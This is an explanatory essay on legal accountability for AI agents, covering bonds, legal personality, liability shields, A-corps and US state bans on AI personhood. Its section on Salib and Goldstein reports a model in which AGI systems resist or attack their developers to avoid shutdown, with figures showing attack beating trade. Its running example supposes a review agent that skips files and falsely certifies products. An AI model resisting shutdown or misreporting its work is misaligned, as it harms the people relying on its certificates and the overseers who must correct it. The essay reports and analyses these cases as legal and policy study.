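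A rich owner may treat forfeited bonds as an expense. A company that gains 8,000 dollars from each false certificate, and forfeits 12,500 dollars on 40% of them, makes an average of 3,000 dollars on each one. A bond above 20,000 dollars would make false certificates unprofitable, but the person setting it would have to know the company's gain, which the company has reason to understate.

Putting a price on misconduct can also change how people think about it. Gneezy and Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that when day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for arriving late, more parents came late. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A company might likewise see its bond as the price of skipping a review.

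This would hardly matter for a purchase order if the bond covered the supplier's whole loss, but it would matter for a safety certificate, which people need to be true. An engineer who signs false certificates can lose her licence, no matter how much money she has. A regulator could apply the same rule to companies, for instance by withdrawing an owner's authority to certify after a second forfeited bond, even if the owner pays every claim on time.

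## Making the agent itself legally liable

People who think only accountable parties should issue certificates could accept AI agents doing so if the law made the agents accountable. If the review agent owned money that a court could take, it would have something to lose, and people harmed by its certificates could sue it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes this as one of two ways to hold agents accountable. The other is to let an agent transact only if it is registered to a person or company that is legally accountable for everything it does.

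Contract law already comes close to this second approach, since the manufacturer is responsible for its purchasing agent's orders. Hadfield and Koh see problems with extending that responsibility to everything an agent does. The law seldom holds people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent, and even strict product liability has exceptions for unforeseeable causes. A principal's liability for a human agent also usually covers only what the agent had actual or apparent authority to do. An owner who tells an AI agent to "go make $1 million" may have little idea what it will do and no reliable way to limit it.

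Making the agent a legal person avoids these problems, because liability would no longer depend on what the owner could have foreseen. But the agent would need assets in its own name, and someone would have to provide them.

### What legal personality consists of

Traditionally, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) quotes a version of this definition from John Chipman Gray's 1909 book on the nature of law. The definition doesn't mention consciousness. US law treats companies, municipalities and ships as persons, and New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River in 2017. A legislature could therefore make the review agent a legal person without deciding whether it has experiences or can really assert anything.

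In business, a legal person can typically own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A victim mostly cares about being able to sue, but suing achieves little if the defendant owns nothing.

A legislature can also grant some of these powers and withhold others. Liebman describes the legal scholar Visa Kurki's theory that personhood is a bundle of separate elements, none of them essential. A baby is a legal person who can sue through a guardian but cannot be liable for damage. American law punished enslaved people for crimes while generally denying that they were persons. So a legislature could let an AI agent own money and defend lawsuits without giving it a vote or a right to stay switched on.

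In 1992, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else's benefit. One objection was that an AI trustee that broke its duties could not compensate anyone or be punished. Solum thought insurance could provide the compensation, but it was less clear how anyone could punish a program.

### Europe's electronic persons

The idea gained its greatest prominence in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a special legal status for robots. Under this status, the most sophisticated robots might in the long run become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution was not binding and listed this as one option among several.

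In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against giving robots legal personality. They argued that companies were a poor model for robots, because companies have people who represent and direct them. The following year, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended assigning liability for AI systems to existing people and organisations, as *Operational Agency* (2026) notes. By October 2020, the European Parliament itself had concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

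The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and EU law has since moved towards making companies responsible for their software. A product liability directive adopted in 2024 makes manufacturers liable for injuries that defective software causes, even if they weren't careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

The European proposal was meant to compensate victims, whereas Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to give AI systems rights so that they are less likely to attack people. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They expect such systems to have goals that partly conflict with ours.

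Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If its goals only partly match the developer's, the developer has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening the system with legal penalties does little to deter it, because it already expects its developer to switch it off.

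Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off doesn't solve the problem either. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and any benefit to one side would come at the other's expense. Contracts can benefit both sides. For example, people might offer computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. Nobody could enforce a contract not to destroy the other side, because there would be no one left to sue, but courts could enforce billions of small bargains. Salib and Goldstein would also give AI systems rights to own property and to sue for injuries, and they point out that companies already have all of these rights.

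Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI system could gain 100 units by attacking the people it deals with, or 10 units a year by trading with them. If it values each year's gain at 95% of the previous year's, trading is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 200 units, which is more than it would gain by attacking. But if there is also a 20% chance each year that its developer switches it off, trading is worth only about 42 units (10 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.8)), and attacking is the better option. The right to trade would therefore give a system that might be switched off little reason not to attack, unless the trade was profitable enough for people to want to keep the system running.

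This argument matters for certificates because a court can take property away from a system that owns it. Salib and Goldstein think this is why duties for AGI systems depend on these basic rights. Even then, a fine would deter the review agent only if it cared about keeping its money.

Salib and Goldstein say that private law rights are "not a panacea" and identify many ways conflict could still arise. An AI system that can earn and keep money can also spend it on things that make it harder to control. Their argument may be right about systems with long-term plans of their own, but a regulator deciding whether to accept the review agent's certificate faces the more ordinary problem that the agent skips files.

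### A shield for owners

In an influential 2017 reply to the European proposal, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant said they expected people to use artificial persons as liability shields. Someone could profit from a risky plan by having a robot carry it out, while anyone injured could sue only the robot.

They compared this to the collapse of the International Tin Council, a body that governments had set up to support the price of tin. The Council had its own legal personality and borrowed heavily to buy tin. When it ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued the member governments, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the governments didn't owe the Council's debts. Courts also seldom make the owners of an ordinary company pay its debts, and it is hard to predict when they will.

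*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) quotes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, who thinks it would be hard to justify treating people as essentially immune from blame because they used a robot. The paper accepts that compulsory insurance or human oversight could stop AI personhood from becoming a loophole, but only with substantial changes to existing law.

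Companies also shield their owners, and most people accept them, but people control a company and feel its losses. If a company pays a large fine, its shareholders lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. A director who broke the law can go to prison. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes responsibility for companies as ultimately tied to identifiable humans. If a court fines an AI agent that nobody depends on, there may be no one who feels the loss.

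Legal personality could also make disputes over blame harder to settle. When the owner, the developer and the firm that set up the agent all blame one another, a law that makes the agent the defendant gives each of them another party to blame.

Supporters of legal personality can answer some of these objections with better design. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", legal persons through which AI systems would own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Anything an AI system did under an A-corp's identity would count as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp couldn't escape liability by arguing that one of its subagents had exceeded its authority. That rule would suit a supplier better than having to argue about apparent authority. According to the paper, owners would probably also want to give their agents separate funds, because few would trust an agent with unlimited access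 to their bank accounts.

But the paper would give the humans who own A-corps limited liability, like shareholders, so an owner could still put very little money into one. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) would allow company structures for AI systems only if any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules that bind other companies. Transparency helps people who can refuse to deal with an underfunded agent, but not bystanders harmed by one.

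### A review agent with 10,000 dollars

Suppose the review agent is a legal person with 10,000 dollars in its account. It certifies a product after skipping half the files, and a defect described in one of the skipped files causes a million dollars in losses. The victims sue the agent and win, but they recover only 1 percent of their losses, before legal fees.

If the victims can still sue the owner, the agent's legal personality adds at most 10,000 dollars to what they could already claim, and that money probably came from the owner anyway. If the agent's liability replaces the owner's, the victims lose the other 990,000 dollars.

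Replacing the owner's liability would also make false certificates more likely. Suppose a careful review costs the owner an extra 5,000 dollars and removes a 1% chance of causing the million-dollar loss. If the owner has to pay for the whole loss, a careless review costs 10,000 dollars on average, so the careful one is worth buying. If the owner can lose only what is in the agent's account, a careless review costs 100 dollars on average, and the owner saves money by skipping files. Where *p* is the chance of a loss, *L* is its size and *A* is what the agent owns, the careful review is worth buying only if it costs less than:

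*p* × min(*L*, *A*)

Here the agent would need more than 500,000 dollars in its account before its owner had a financial reason to pay for careful reviews. The owner has a strong incentive to keep the balance well below that, and could do so by collecting the agent's fees every evening or by using a new agent with a new 10,000 dollars for each certificate.

Company law has rules against emptying a company to cheat its creditors, and a legislature could apply them to agents. It could also require each agent to carry a million dollars of insurance. The victims would then get their money, but the owner could buy the same insurance or post a bond without making the agent a legal person.

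Legal personality is easier to defend for an agent that places purchase orders than for one that reviews products. If a purchasing agent were a legal person with $10,000 and offered to buy parts for $40,000, the supplier could check the agent's account and ask for payment in advance, as it would with a thinly funded company. People hurt by a defective product have no chance to demand similar security from the review agent before they are harmed.

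The same agent would supply the parts of accountability very unevenly:

| | What personality would add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A court could demand answers from the agent as a party to the case | Assurance that the answers describe what the agent actually did |
| Sanction | The agent could lose its money or its right to certify | A reason to think that this would change its behaviour, or that the owner would care |
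| Compensation | Up to 10,000 dollars | The other 990,000 dollars |
| Correction | A court could order the agent to stop certifying | Someone to fix the agent, and a way to stop the owner from launching a copy |

The owner can supply much of what the agent lacks as a liable party, because the owner controls the agent's logs, instructions and budget. A regulator therefore seems to have little reason to release the owner from liability.

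### Agents without owners

The case for giving an agent legal personality is stronger when no owner is left to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares an ownerless agent to a ship whose owner is far away. If a ship causes damage and its owner doesn't come to court, the court can seize the ship or its cargo and sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

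If the review agent's owner had died and the agent had kept earning fees, victims would rather have its 10,000 dollars than nothing. But the court would have to be able to seize the money. A bank will freeze an account on a court's order, but nobody can move cryptocurrency without the private key, and the agent might be the only one that has it. Arresting software is harder than arresting a ship, because another copy may be running in a different country. An agent built on a model that anyone can download would also sell for very little at auction.

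Victims might be able to recover money from an agent without the law making it a person. US courts already hear cases against property itself, such as the federal forfeiture case *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency*. A legislature could let victims claim against an ownerless agent's money in much the same way, without giving the agent a right to make contracts or sue anyone.

### States that have ruled it out

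Several US states have passed or considered laws against AI personhood. In early December 2026 the position in seven of them was:

| State | Status | What the law or bill does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements or inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Defines "person" for interpreting state statutes, without an outright ban |
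| Utah | Law since 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in the state code |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate | Would declare that AI systems are not persons and cannot hold legal rights |
| Ohio | Not passed | Would declare AI systems non-conscious and deny them personhood |
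| Kentucky | Proposed in September 2026 | Would confirm that AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability |

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts related bills in twelve states since 2022, four of which have passed. Only Idaho's and Utah's laws outright forbid granting AI personhood. Liebman explains that North Dakota's bill began as a ban, but legislators replaced it with a definition. Tennessee's law, tracked by FastDemocracy, also relies on a definition.

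Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the bill stalled in the Senate. Its sponsor may try again. Trau wrote in November, in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026), that Ohio legislators would probably miss their December deadline. Representative Adrielle Camuel proposed the Kentucky bill, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

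The sponsors had different motives. Ohio's appealed to the belief that humans bear God's image, while Oklahoma's wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", which is the liability-shield objection. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost accepts that companies shouldn't be able to blame their software, but objects that none of these laws expires or provides for a scientific review. He suggests that Oklahoma's could have lapsed after ten years unless legislators renewed it. That seems a sensible compromise, since a ban on personhood doesn't require a permanent finding that machines can't be conscious. An animal-rights group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June.

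These bans may also miss an indirect way to get much the same result. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2016 argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that American company law already lets an AI system direct a company. Someone forms a limited liability company, a common business type, and writes into its operating agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides. The company is a legal person even though the program is not, so it can own property, sign contracts and defend lawsuits. The founder might then withdraw and leave the company with no human members, though lawyers dispute whether it could survive for long.

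Such a company could have $10,000 in the bank and nobody in charge, and still issue the review agent's certificate in its own name. A regulator worried about this would do better to control who may certify than to define "person". It could require every certifying company to name a human director who is responsible for its certificates, and to hold enough money or insurance to pay for a false one.
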